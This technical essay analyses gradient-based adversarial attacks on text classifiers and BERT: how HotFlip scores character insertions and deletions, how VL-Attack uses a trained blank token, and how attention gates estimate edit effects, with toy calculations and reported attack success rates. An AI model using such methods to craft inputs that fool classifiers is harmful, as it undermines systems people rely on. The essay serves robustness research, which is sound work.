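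The trouble comes from following the slope to the other end. We can see this in the toy model by giving the sentence (0, 1) a third slot and filling it with the number −10 as padding, which has almost no weight. Inserting a 2 has the same exact effect wherever it goes, but the estimates are very different:

| Place of the 2 | New row | Substitutions | Summed estimate | Estimate divided by √(2N) | Exact loss change |
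|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | (2, 0, 1) | 3 | −0.784 | −0.320 | +0.844 |
| Middle | (0, 2, 1) | 2 | +0.926 | +0.463 | +0.844 |
| End | (0, 1, 2) | 1 | −0.001 | −0.001 | +0.844 |

The front insertion replaces 0 with 2, 1 with 0 and the padding with 1. Its estimate has two sources of error, and the first is the error in each separate substitution. The three estimates are +0.145, −0.928 and −0.001, while the exact changes are +1.000, −0.731 and +0.114.

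Even these exact figures add up to only +0.383, less than half the true change, because they measure each substitution separately, and the substitutions affect one another. Replacing the 1 with 0 lowers the loss in the original sentence, but raises it by 0.031 once the 2 is in the first slot and has most of the weight.

The estimate can be worse for deletions. Deleting the 0 turns the row into (1, −10, −10), for which the summed estimate is −10.13 and the exact change is +0.269. The error is this large because the toy model's padding value, −10, is far from every word in the vocabulary. A real network's padding symbol may be closer. But every deletion puts padding in a slot that held a letter, so its score always depends on the derivative for a symbol that carries no content.

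### What the shift does to a word

The sum also misrepresents the edit in a real character model. The first layer of the HotFlip classifier has 1,000 filters that slide along the word, each covering six characters. Deleting the "l" from "lowered" moves "owered" one slot to the left but leaves it intact, so a filter that responded to those six letters before will still respond to them. Networks of this kind usually keep each filter's strongest response wherever in the word it occurs, so the shift itself has little effect. The formula nevertheless treats the deletion as seven letter replacements and adds them up.

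Ebrahimi and colleagues examined the network's representations of the edited words, and the results fit this account. The words closest to "owered" were "powered", "empowered", "owed" and "overpowered", while those closest to "pas!t" were "pasturing", "pasture", "pastor" and "Task". Ebrahimi remarks in the dissertation that a deletion often preserves something of the word, such as its prefix or tense, which makes it a milder change.

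The number of terms also depends on the position of the edit. Adding "!" to the end of "past" takes one substitution, and adding it to the front takes five. The inserted character appears only in the first term, and the shift adds the same amount whichever character goes in, just as the placeholder effect does. So the best-scoring insertion at any slot is also the best-scoring replacement, except when the insertion would double the letter already there. For example, the formula ranks the candidates for "pas?t" in the same order as those for "pas?", although the first word keeps its "t" and the second loses it.

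Dividing the summed estimate by √(2N), where N is the number of substitutions, is a convention, not a mathematical requirement. The undivided sum is the first-order estimate of the loss change, and the divided score is the slope per unit of distance. Suppose the sum is 3 for a deletion that takes seven substitutions and 2 for a single substitution. The deletion ranks first on the sums, but after division the scores are 0.80 and 1.41, and the substitution ranks first. In practice the choice may not matter much. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) reports that dividing by √(2N) or by 2N "had little impact", but gives no figures.

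### Recomputing after every edit

HotFlip limits the error with a beam search, which keeps the best few partly edited texts at each step and extends each by one more edit. The program recomputes the gradient on every text it keeps, so the second edit's estimate starts from the text as the first edit left it. The original version scored a text by summing the estimates for its edits, which carried early errors forward. The translation study by Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced the earlier estimates with the true loss so far and added an estimate only for the next edit, and this worked better.

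As with a shortlist, an edit that scores too low at the start is never tried. In the toy model, an attacker trying to raise the loss would skip the front insertion, although it is as damaging as the middle one.

Ebrahimi's dissertation compares the gradient search, with a beam of 10, to an exact search, with a beam of 5, that ran the classifier on every possible change. On sentences averaging 44 characters, both fooled the classifier every time. The exact search needed only one change for 59% of the sentences, compared with 34% for the gradient search, but the gradient search was about 90 times faster on average. The comparison doesn't separate insertions and deletions from substitutions, so it can't show how much of the difference the shift sum caused.

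### The attack on a news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG's News, a set of news articles in four categories, with a classifier that fed the filters' output into a two-layer LSTM. The search used a beam of 10 and could change at most 10% of a text's characters. To protect the meaning, it was not allowed to turn a word into another word in the vocabulary. On average, it changed 4.18% of the characters to make the classifier choose a wrong category with at least 50% confidence. When they counted only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence, the attack still succeeded on more than 90% of the texts.

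Random changes had a success rate of only 2.7%, according to the dissertation, and a beam search guided by random numbers instead of gradients reached 6.2%. The median accuracy of human readers fell only slightly, from 87.49% on the original texts to 85.71% on the altered ones. A word-level version of HotFlip, which only substituted words and had to stay close to the original meaning, found just 41 successful examples, 2% of the film reviews that its classifier had labelled correctly.

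HotFlip's character attack chose substitutions about 80% of the time, deletions roughly 13%, and insertions roughly 7%. These proportions might reflect real weaknesses in the classifier or the way HotFlip scores edits.

The number of candidates doesn't explain how often each kind of edit wins. With an alphabet of 80 characters, a four-letter word allows 316 substitutions, 400 insertions and 4 deletions. If the scores for all three had a similar spread, insertions would win about as often as substitutions, and deletions would almost never win. The divisor favours substitutions. It also slightly favours deletions over insertions, because an insertion takes one more substitution than a deletion at the same place. But the divisor can't account for much if it had as little effect here as in the later work.

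The dissertation reports a run in which the attack could use only one kind of edit, on news texts of up to 25 words:

| Edit allowed | Correct predictions turned wrong | Average number of changes | Wrong predictions turned correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 99.39% | 3.64 | 15.62% |
| Insertion | 82.92% | 3.95 | 40.10% |
| Deletion | 79.26% | 4.69 | 32.81% |

Substitutions were the strongest edit here too, which suggests that the scoring alone doesn't explain the 80%. Insertions did slightly better than deletions and needed fewer changes, yet the mixed attack chose deletions twice as often. The deletion scores may have been too high, or deletions may have been worth making only at certain points in a text, which the mixed attack found. This run can't show which explanation is right, because it used the same estimates to choose every edit.

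The last column may indicate a problem with the shift sum, depending on which loss the attack was raising. If it was the loss for the true category, then each wrong prediction that became correct was a text in which the edits lowered the loss instead, and this happened two and a half times as often with insertions as with substitutions. If it was the loss for the category the classifier had predicted, a correct answer was just one of the possible results.

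Translation models gave a different mix of edits under the same scoring, so the model and the language clearly matter. Insertions were the most common edit for German to English, and the attack almost never used deletions in either direction. But Ebrahimi attributes the many insertions to the shift itself, because the gradients were much larger in the translation models and the shifted characters contributed a large estimated loss. The estimate can't show whether the real loss rose as much. An exact search over all edits, with a count of which kind was chosen at each step, would show this. The dissertation's own exact search could have supplied that count, but the dissertation reports only the number of changes and the time they took.

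### Later tests of the shift estimate

None of the studies that built on HotFlip compares the shift estimate with the exact loss change for each edit. The translation study made this comparison only for substitutions. It made the best-scoring substitution in every word of a sentence and found a rank correlation of 0.61 between the estimated and true increases in loss.

The paper offers only indirect evidence for the other edits. The experimenters altered every word once, either at random or by the gradient, and measured the damage by BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one. Gradient-chosen substitutions lowered BLEU by 1.78 to 2.71 points more than random ones, depending on the source language. The gap was 0.11 to 1.20 points for insertions and 0.10 to 0.87 for deletions. For swaps of two neighbouring characters, which HotFlip scores as two substitutions, the gradient's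 choices did less damage than random ones in German and Czech.

Within a word, there is little to choose for a deletion or swap except its position, so the gradient could help less. This explanation doesn't apply to insertions, which offer at least as many options as substitutions. But random insertions were already very damaging, and BLEU was between 3.9 and 7 in all these attacks, so it could not fall much further. Gradient-chosen insertions were the most damaging attack of all on German.

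Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) ran a stricter test in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*. They limited the allowed edits enough to try every combination, which gives a character model's true worst-case accuracy, and compared this with its accuracy under HotFlip. Each set of edits combined typing errors that replace a character with its neighbour on the keyboard and one other kind of edit. The last column below, calculated from their figures, covers the texts that the model first classified correctly but that some allowed combination could make it misclassify. It gives the share of these texts that HotFlip made the model misclassify.

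| Data | Other edit allowed | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy in the worst case | Breakable texts that HotFlip broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | Swap | 71.5% | 60.1% | 58% |
| AG's News | Deletion | 79.0% | 62.5% | 34% |
| AG's News | Insertion | 79.1% | 59.0% | 29% |
| Film reviews | Swap | 36.5% | 23.0% | 75% |
| Film reviews | Deletion | 50.7% | 25.8% | 51% |
| Film reviews | Insertion | 51.0% | 24.4% | 49% |

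On both collections, HotFlip missed far more breakable texts when the edits could change the length. We would expect this if the shift estimate is poor, but the result doesn't measure the estimate directly, because the beam search can also fail and the substitutions are mixed in with the other edits. The networks were also simpler than HotFlip's original target and read a text as a single string of characters, so an early insertion shifts everything after it. The paper describes HotFlip's scoring only as an operation on the embeddings and doesn't explain how it handled the shift. HotFlip doesn't always fail when edits can change the length. On a word-level model, where the edits were synonym substitutions, deleting a common word and repeating a word, it found about three quarters of the breakable texts.

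Later papers mostly dropped this part of the method. *White-to-Black* (2019), which trains a network to imitate HotFlip's choices, notes that HotFlip models insertions and deletions as several substitutions, but keeps only single substitutions "for simplicity". *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) calls HotFlip a "token substitution method", and *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) uses it only to replace tokens.

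The formula also doesn't work for most current models. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, point out that ranking characters by their embedding gradients is valid only for character-level models. A model that reads larger tokens has no separate position for each letter. Inserting an exclamation mark inside "past" can change how the tokenizer splits the word and how many tokens it produces, so the edit no longer fits in a row of fixed length.

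## Inserting a blank token that the model has learned to ignore

HotFlip's sum needs a row with spare letter slots, which models that read larger tokens don't have. In *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) returned to the placeholder and tried to make it harmless. The gradient at a placeholder leaves out the placeholder effect, which would be close to zero if the model ignored the placeholder. Their attack, VL-Attack (for "variable-length"), therefore uses a special blank token that the model is trained with.

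### Training the blank and scoring the edits

The attack targets BERT, a model first trained to fill in hidden words. People then fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on labelled examples, for a particular task such as telling good film reviews from bad ones. During fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues insert one blank at a random place in each training text, keep the correct label, and train on the longer text instead of the original. The blank can appear anywhere and with any label, so it gives no clue to the answer, and they conclude that the model learns to treat it as an empty space.

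To score an insertion, the program puts a blank in a gap, runs the model forwards and backwards on the longer sentence, and applies the substitution formula to the blank:

insertion score = (e(new) − e(blank)) · dL*/de(blank)

L* is the loss of the sentence with the blank. The program repeats this for every gap and takes the word and gap with the highest score. This comparison is sound to the extent that the blank has no effect in any gap. It would be unsound with an ordinary placeholder, whose own effect varies from gap to gap. The program uses the fine-tuned BERT to find the words that best fit the context and scores only those.

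A deletion runs the other way. Replacing a token with the blank is a substitution, which the gradient can estimate, and removing the blank afterwards should cost nothing if the model ignores it. The estimate is then

estimated change from deleting token i = (e(blank) − e_i) · dL/de_i

This gradient comes from the original sentence, so one backward pass scores every possible deletion.

Guo and colleagues print this score with the two embeddings swapped, as (e_i − e(blank)) · dL/de_i. They call it the token's importance and delete the token with the largest value. As printed, the rule picks the token whose deletion should lower the loss for the correct answer the most, which would help the model. But they describe the score as taking account of the increase in loss, and their deletions worked much better than random ones, so the error is probably in the printed formula, not in their code.

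At each step the program picks substitution, insertion or deletion at random, finds the best edit of that kind, and makes it unless a separate sentence encoder rates the result as too different from the original. It stops when the model makes an error or when the number of edits reaches 30% of the text's length. Because the kind of edit is random, the program never compares an insertion with a substitution, so the blank's neutrality matters mainly for choosing where to insert and for deletions.

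### An ignored token has a weak gradient

In the toy model, a perfectly trained blank would have no effect in any sentence. It would need separate numbers for its information and for the score that sets its weight, because its weight must be close to zero whatever information it holds. Suppose its information is 0 and its score is −4.605, which gives it a weight of exp(−4.605) = 0.01. Inserting it into (0, 1) changes the loss by only −0.002.

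The derivative of the loss has the same two parts as before. It is p with respect to a token's information and p × (information − L) with respect to its score, where p is the token's share of the weight and L is the loss of its sentence. For the blank, these are 0.00268 and −0.00196. Turning the blank into a 2 raises its information by 2 and its score by 6.605, so the estimated change in loss is 2 × 0.00268 − 6.605 × 0.00196 = −0.0076. The table gives the estimates for the other edits of (0, 1).

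| Edit | Estimate using the blank | Exact loss change |
|---|---|---|
| Insert 2 | −0.0076 | +0.844 |
| Insert 1 | −0.0083 | +0.114 |
| Insert 0 | −0.0090 | −0.155 |
| Insert −1 | −0.0097 | −0.156 |
| Insert −2 | −0.0105 | −0.096 |
| Delete 0 | +0.905 | +0.269 |
| Delete 1 | −1.833 | −0.731 |

The placeholder effect has almost gone, but the insertion estimates are still useless for predicting the change in loss. All of them are tiny and negative, even though inserting a 2 raises the loss by 0.844. As with the very low placeholder −10 earlier, a token that gets almost no weight also has almost no gradient. The estimates correctly rank 2 first for raising the loss, but they rank −2 first for lowering it, although −1 and 0 lower it more.

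The deletion estimates are better: they have the right signs and the right order, but are about three times too large. For a deletion, the program takes the gradient at a real word, which has plenty of weight, and only the end of the path lies in the flat region around the blank. Making the blank even easier to ignore worsens both kinds of estimate. When the blank's weight is 0.0001, the estimate for inserting a 2 shrinks to −0.0002 and the one for deleting the 0 grows to +1.811.

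The same trade-off appears in exact form in Gong (2026), in *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens*, who redesigned attention so that one particular token has no influence at all. An embedding of all zeros might seem neutral already. In ordinary attention it isn't, because a token's weight is the exponential of its score, and a score of 0 gives a weight of 1. That 1 joins the total, so every other token's share falls. Gong multiplies each token's weight by a presence factor,

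presence = ‖h‖² / (τ + ‖h‖²)

where ‖h‖ is the length of the token's vector and τ a small constant. The factor is 0 for the zero vector and close to 1 for ordinary tokens. In a small transformer for tables of data, adding one zero token shifted the predictions by 0.074 with ordinary attention and by 0.00004 with Gong's version. But near zero the factor grows with the square of the vector's length, so its slope at the zero vector is exactly zero. If all the model's other parts ignored the token too, a gradient taken there would predict that inserting any word changes nothing.

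The loss around a trained blank in BERT may not be this flat. Fine-tuning only affects what happens at the blank's own embedding, and the loss could still change steeply a short distance away. This would have to be measured, and Guo and colleagues don't report the size of the gradient at the blank.

Gong's guarantee also requires the other tokens to keep their position numbers. BERT numbers positions from the start of the text, so inserting a blank in the middle raises the position number of every later token by one. Fine-tuning with randomly placed blanks may teach the model to tolerate this shift, but the shift remains even if the blank gets no attention.

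### The attack on BERT

Guo and colleagues tested VL-Attack on 1,000 texts from each of four collections: two sets of reviews, SNLI, and the similar MNLI. The researchers compared VL-Attack with a word-level version of HotFlip, which relies mainly on substitutions.

| Data | Accuracy before | After VL-Attack | Tokens changed | After HotFlip | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 90.4% | 3.5% | 1.3% | 8.2% | 2.7% |
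| Yelp restaurant reviews | 96.8% | 4.8% | 3.7% | 9.2% | 12.3% |
| SNLI | 90.0% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| MNLI | 85.1% | 5.3% | 7.3% | 8.0% | 9.4% |

VL-Attack did more damage with fewer changes on all four datasets. The 1.3% of tokens it changed on IMDB is about three tokens in a 230-token review. The results are from 2021, on a model from 2018, so they are weak evidence of how easily such an attack would succeed today.

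Guo and colleagues also don't show that insertions and deletions caused the difference in results. VL-Attack and HotFlip differ in other ways, including how they shortlist words, and the paper reports no run of VL-Attack with substitutions alone. It is also unclear whether they ran HotFlip on the model trained with blanks or on an ordinary fine-tuned BERT. They list two black-box attacks, which left IMDB accuracy at 11.4% and 13.6%, but took those scores from an earlier paper.

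Some of VL-Attack's successes may not be model errors, because its edits may have changed the correct answer. Three people read 100 of the altered texts from MNLI and IMDB and found that the original label still applied to 85% of the IMDB texts but only 77% of the MNLI ones. HotFlip did worse, with 73% and 60%. In one MNLI example, VL-Attack turned "Rome ceased to be a republic" into "Rome not come to be a republic", which is one word longer, and the model switched its answer from contradiction to entailment.

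A larger limitation is that the attack needs a model trained with the blank. A model already in use has no embedding for this token, so a tester would have to fine-tune a copy and attack that. The copy's weaknesses may resemble the original's, which the tester could check by running the original on the texts that fooled the copy. Guo and colleagues don't report such a check.

The altered texts did help in training. Some translation models fix the length of a translation before generating it, and a wrong guess spoils the result. Fine-tuning such a model on VL-Attack's texts raised its German-to-English BLEU score from 31.71 to 33.18, whereas HotFlip's texts raised it only to 32.05. On two other language pairs, the gains were about 0.5 points with VL-Attack and close to zero with HotFlip. Edits that change the length evidently helped these models in a way that HotFlip's edits did not, but the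 gains don't depend on VL-Attack scoring the edits accurately.

### Weighing the ablation

Guo and colleagues tested the blank itself by rerunning the attack on IMDB with one part weakened at a time. One version used BERT's mask token as the placeholder for insertions, and the other deleted tokens at random.

| Version | Accuracy after attack | Tokens changed | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
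| Full VL-Attack | 3.5% | 1.3% | 0.87 |
| Mask token as placeholder | 5.6% | 3.9% | 0.77 |
| Random deletion | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.80 |

The attack needed three times as many changes with the mask token, which supports the claim that the choice of placeholder matters. It makes sense that the mask token does badly, because BERT's training uses it to mark a hidden word. Inserting one therefore signals an additional, unknown word, while the blank is meant to signal no word at all.

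*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes better use of a mask token, in a language model that works by filling in masked positions. It treats the token as a learned sign for "no information at this position" and measures a word's influence by following the gradient from the mask's embedding to the word's. This procedure doesn't change the text's length, so the mask only has to hide a word. According to the paper, models that write from left to right, as most current ones do, have no such token and were never trained to treat padding or a zero embedding as missing information.

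The ablation is less clear about why the blank did better. Guo and colleagues take the mask token's lower similarity, 0.77 against 0.87, as a sign that it disturbs the context. But the placeholder is gone from the finished text, and the mask token led to three times as many edits, which would lower the similarity anyway. They also don't say whether they fine-tuned BERT with randomly inserted mask tokens for this test. If they didn't, they compared a trained placeholder with an untrained one, and a trained mask token might have done as well as the blank.

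Adding the measured placeholder effect to each insertion score could have distinguished between these explanations without any training. If the mask token then did as well as the blank, the blank's advantage would come from its neutrality. If the blank still did better, its gradients would also have to be better. For insertions, this correction serves the main purpose of the trained blank without altering the model. For deletions, it would require a separate run for each token.

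Random deletion is too weak a baseline to validate the deletion score, because most words in a long review hardly affect the prediction and almost any rule that used the gradient would do better. A fairer baseline would delete the token with the largest gradient and ignore the blank, which would show whether the distance from the blank adds anything. Both weakened versions changed more of the text than HotFlip, which changed 2.7%. VL-Attack has to make whichever kind of edit it draws, so poorly chosen insertions or deletions can be worse than none.

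No experiment compares a predicted loss change with the exact one for any of the three edits. None measures the loss with and without the blank either, although that would take only one extra run per gap. The attack's success therefore shows that the scores were good enough to guide a search that had many attempts at each text, but the error in each score is unknown.

### Whether models learn to ignore an empty token

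The training objective rewards the right answer when the blank is present but never compares it with the answer when the blank is absent, so the model can satisfy the objective without learning to ignore the blank. For example, a model could give the correct label a probability of 0.99 with the blank and 0.80 without it. It would classify both versions correctly, but inserting the blank would lower the loss by 0.213. Research on tokens without content suggests that models often learn to use them.

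Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, trained a language model on text in which a tenth of the tokens were "pause" tokens inserted at random places, but didn't train it to predict them. In fine-tuning and testing, they added 10 or 50 more pauses before the answer to give the model extra computation steps. The model did better than an ordinary one on eight of nine tasks, although they had thought it might skip the pauses. When they removed the pauses, none of the models fine-tuned with them did as well as an ordinary one.

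This recipe is close to the one for the blank, but it used far more pauses and added them in pretraining. When Goyal and colleagues introduced the pauses only in fine-tuning, the gains were smaller and appeared on about five tasks, while performance on the others stayed the same or fell. A single blank added in fine-tuning may well have a small effect.

Using such a token can help a model, however. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proved that adding pause tokens enlarges the set of functions that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute. In its experiments, two-layer transformers with pause tokens learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, which they seemed unable to learn without them. *Padding Tone* (2025) found something similar in models that generate images from text, where the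 padding that fills out short prompts stays visible to the model. In some of the six models it examined, the padding tokens seemed to act as "registers", storing information for later steps.

Fine-tuning with empty tokens can also change how a model behaves after the tokens are removed. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, fine-tuned a model of 1.7 billion parameters with pauses at random places in the text. The model scored 1.7 points lower on mathematics and 0.2 points higher on programming than it did with ordinary fine-tuning. Pauses at the ends of reasoning steps raised both scores by 2.5 points. So a BERT fine-tuned with blanks may differ from an ordinary one even on text without blanks.

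Kim and colleagues also trained a small transformer on one artificial task and then on a second, with or without pauses. The model trained with pauses forgot much less of the first task, with a loss of about 1.5 on that task, compared with 6 without pauses. They suggest that pauses create a context distinct from ordinary text, so the new learning interferes less with the model's behaviour on text without pauses. If so, the model is not ignoring the pauses. However, the experiment put a pause after every token, which is a much larger change than adding one blank per text.

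The best evidence that training can make a token nearly inert comes from *Pair-In, Pair-Out* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026). They built a faster language model that merges each pair of tokens into one vector, with padding in the second place when it has only one reliable token. During training they inserted padding at random in up to a quarter of the pairs, and they report that the trained model "effectively" ignores it. The merged vector for a token and padding had a cosine similarity of 0.70 with the token's own embedding, compared with 0.49 when the second token was real. Even if padding had no effect, the similarity might still be below 1, because merging also transforms the token it keeps. Neither figure measures a change in loss.

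Tan and colleagues trusted only the model they had trained in this way to ignore padding. A second, unmodified model supplied the training targets, and they removed all padding from its input because it had never seen padding in the middle of a text. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, show why this was sensible. They put between 1 and 128 padding tokens in front of prompts for ten chat models and let the models read them as real input. The answers of the two Llama 2 models and Qwen-1.8B got much worse with four or more padding tokens, while the Gemma models hardly changed. With eight padding tokens, the smaller Llama 2 model gave an empty reply when asked whether it was human.

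A token that receives little attention isn't necessarily neutral either. Shi and colleagues found that their strings of slashes received almost no attention, yet still changed the models' accuracy. A more direct approach would be to fine-tune on each text with and without the blank, and penalize any difference between the two outputs. That would train the model to make the placeholder effect small, at least on texts like those in the training set. But an attack soon moves away from such texts, because each edit makes the sentence stranger before the next blank is inserted.

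## Giving a token a degree of presence between absent and present

A gate needs no training, whereas the blank must be trained into a model and may still be only roughly neutral. The gate is a number g from 0 to 1 that multiplies a token's attention weight just before the model rescales all the weights to add up to 1. At g = 0 the other tokens get no information from the new token, and at g = 1 it affects them as an ordinary token would. A transformer can compute an output for every value in between, so the loss has a derivative with respect to g even at g = 0, where the token is absent.

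Transformers turn attention scores into weights with the softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total. Adding log g to a token's score therefore multiplies its exponential by g, which acts as a gate on the token. A gate between 0 and 1 hides the token partly, and a gate of 0 hides it completely. *Dynamic Context Pruning for Efficient and Interpretable Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) uses this method in a language model that learns to drop earlier tokens as it writes.

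### The gate in one attention layer

Let o be a layer's output for the original sentence. It is the weighted average of the tokens' values, where a value is the information that a token passes on. Let v be the new token's value, and let r be its weight before rescaling, divided by the sum of the other tokens' weights. With a gate, the output is

o(g) = (o + g × r × v) / (1 + g × r)

and its derivative with respect to the gate is

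do/dg = r × (v − o) / (1 + g × r)²

At g = 0 the derivative is r × (v − o). The exact effect of inserting the token is o(1) − o(0), or r × (v − o) / (1 + r). In one layer, the derivative therefore always has the right sign but is too large by a factor of 1 + r. It measures the effect of the first small increase in g, when the original words still have nearly all the weight. As g increases, the new token adds to the total weight, so each further step has less effect.

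In the toy model, the output is the loss and v is the word's number. For the sentence (0, 1), r is exp(v) divided by 3.718.

| Inserted word | r | Estimate from gate 0 | Exact loss change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.036 | −0.099 | −0.096 |
| −1 | 0.099 | −0.171 | −0.156 |
| 0 | 0.269 | −0.197 | −0.155 |
| 1 | 0.731 | +0.197 | +0.114 |
| 2 | 1.987 | +2.522 | +0.844 |

All five estimates have the right sign, whereas the estimates from the blank were negative for every word. The estimate for 2 is three times the exact change because 2 has about twice the weight of the other two words together. The forward pass already computes r, so in a single layer we could divide the estimate by 1 + r to get the exact change.

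The gate also avoids the weak gradient that made the blank's estimates tiny. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a study of edits to a model's internal states, notes that a small attention weight α becomes large only after the score rises by about log(1/α), which is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01 and grows without limit as the weight approaches 0. A gate acts on the weight itself, so the step from absent to present has a finite length and the slope at the start doesn't vanish.

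### A separate derivative for every candidate

The gate derivative applies to only one particular word. At gate 0, the loss doesn't depend on the absent word's embedding, so the gradient with respect to that embedding is exactly zero. The substitution formula uses this gradient to score the whole vocabulary after one backward pass, so here it would give every word a score of zero.

The gate derivative r × (v − o) differs from word to word, but r contains an exponential, so no single dot product gives the derivative for all words. An attacker could differentiate it again, with respect to the embedding, and extrapolate from a placeholder word, but this leads to the same kind of error as before. In the toy model, the gate derivative at the placeholder 0 is −0.197 and its slope is +0.072 per unit. This predicts −0.052 for the word 2, whose gate derivative is actually +2.522.

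An attacker can get the individual derivatives with less computation by putting many candidate tokens into the same run, each with its own gate. This works because tokens with a gate of 0 don't affect the original words or one another. Each candidate must still be able to attend to the original words and itself. One backward pass then gives the derivative for every gate. Each candidate adds about as much computation as one extra token instead of a whole sentence, which is roughly a twentyfold saving for a 20-word sentence. But trying 40,000 words in each of 21 gaps still adds 840,000 tokens, whereas substitutions add none.

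A gate of 0 may also fail to reproduce the original sentence, because the absent token, like the blank, keeps its place and shifts the position numbers of the later tokens. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) identifies position numbers as the difference between hiding a token from attention and deleting it. The shift can matter a great deal, as the inflated measurements in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* showed. An attacker could give the later tokens their old position numbers, but then the sentence at gate 1 would be wrong, because two of its tokens would share a number. Comparing the model's output on the original sentence with its output at gate 0 shows how much the empty place matters.

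*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2024) uses gates of this kind to relax the length of a text. In its ablation, the mean loss was 0.092 ± 0.014 without the relaxed length and 0.085 ± 0.010 with it, a difference smaller than either standard error.

### Why the formula fails in a real network

A transformer layer has several attention heads, each with its own scores and values. Each head's derivative overstates the exact change by a different factor, so even the sign of their sum can be wrong. Suppose the loss is the sum of two heads' outputs. The new token has r = 2 and v − o = 1 in the first head, and r = 0.1 and v − o = −10 in the second. The gate derivatives are +2 and −1, which predict that the loss rises by 1. The exact changes are +0.667 and −0.909, so the loss falls by 0.242.

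Later layers add further errors. The second layer computes both its scores and its values from the first layer's changed outputs, and the two changes multiply. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, which both depend on the text. If an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, the score is 180, and setting the input to zero lowers it by 180. The gradient predicts a fall of 360, because it counts the whole product twice, once for the query and once for the key. A gradient taken at an input of zero would predict no change.

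Layer normalization also interferes. It rescales each token's vector to a standard size, so when one contribution to the vector disappears, it enlarges the others, which partly makes up for the loss. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), which uses attention to predict the effect of hiding parts of an image, warns that the attention formula describes only one pathway. Later layers transform and redistribute the signal.

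Effects can also cancel between layers. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared gradient estimates with the true effects of swapping parts of a language model's internal state. A part can affect the output directly and also through later layers, in opposite directions. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in the indirect one can make the estimate far smaller than the true total. For two of the parts the gradient underrated most, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total. The paper's remedy repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking that layer's gradient each time, and averages the sizes of the estimates. This reduces the cancellation but discards the sign of the effect, which someone trying to raise the loss needs.

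### Deleting a word

Deleting a word moves its gate from 1 to 0. At g = 1 the derivative is r × (v − o) / (1 + r)², where o is now the output without the word. The exact effect of deletion is −r × (v − o) / (1 + r), so the estimate from gate 1 is too small by a factor of 1 + r. Unlike insertion, deletion doesn't involve choosing a new word, and one backward pass gives the gate derivatives for all the words in the sentence.

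The more common estimate is the negative of a word's embedding multiplied by its gradient, which is the substitution formula with the zero vector as the new word. The table compares the two estimates with the exact results for the sentence (0, 1, 2), in which the word 2 has two thirds of the weight.

| Word removed | Estimate from gate 1 | Embedding times gradient | Exact, number set to 0 | Exact, word deleted |
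|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.142 | 0 | 0 | +0.156 |
| 1 | +0.141 | −0.104 | −0.001 | +0.186 |
| 2 | −0.283 | −1.896 | −0.999 | −0.844 |

The gate again gets every sign right, but its estimate for the 2 is a third of the true change. Embedding times gradient gives more than twice the true change for the 2 and the wrong sign for the 1. It predicts no effect for the 0 because that word's embedding is zero, but deleting the word raises the loss by 0.156.

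The gate's error is worst for the most influential words. If the vocabulary also included a 5, deleting it from (0, 1, 5) would lower the loss by 4.165, but the gate would predict a fall of only 0.102. The 5 would seem less important than the 2 in (0, 1, 2), although deleting the 5 would change the loss five times as much. The predicted fall is small because nearly all the weight is already on the 5, so opening or closing its gate slightly has almost no effect.

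This flattening, called saturation, also occurs outside attention. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that score input features, illustrates it with a function that changes by 0.993 when a feature goes from absent to present. The slope at the feature's actual value is only 0.034, so the gradient makes the feature look nearly irrelevant.

Taking the derivative partway along the path gives a better estimate. With the gate half open, the derivative for the word 2 is 0.634, much closer to the true change of 0.844 than the derivatives at gate 0 (2.522) and gate 1 (0.283). In a single layer, the square root of the product of the two end derivatives is exactly the true change, because one is too large and the other too small by the same factor. This symmetry doesn't hold in a deep network, where the two end derivatives may even have opposite signs. For swaps of internal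 states, *Whose Effect Is It?* found that gradients from the midpoint came closer to the true effect than gradients from the starting state. It also notes that researchers still list whether the first-order estimate is adequate as an open problem.

Kramár and colleagues avoid the worst of the saturation by computing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after it. The same idea works for deletion in the toy model. Removing the 2 changes the weights of the three words from 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 to 0.269, 0.731 and 0. The derivative of the loss with respect to each weight is that word's number, so the estimate is 0.486 − 1.330 = −0.844, which is exact. In a real network, the estimate still treats the later layers as linear. Kramár and colleagues put the compute needed to correct all the queries and keys in a model at less than two forward passes.

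### When two words do the same job

A gradient can be right about a single deletion and still mislead about deleting several tokens. In the sentence (0, 2, 2), deleting either 2 lowers the loss by only 0.112, because the other 2 takes over most of its weight. Deleting both lowers it by 1.873, over eight times the sum of the separate effects. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They prove that the gradient with respect to a token's attention score, which equals the gate derivative at g = 1, shrinks towards zero when the other heavily weighted tokens carry the same information. They found such cases in every text they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per text depending on the model and data.

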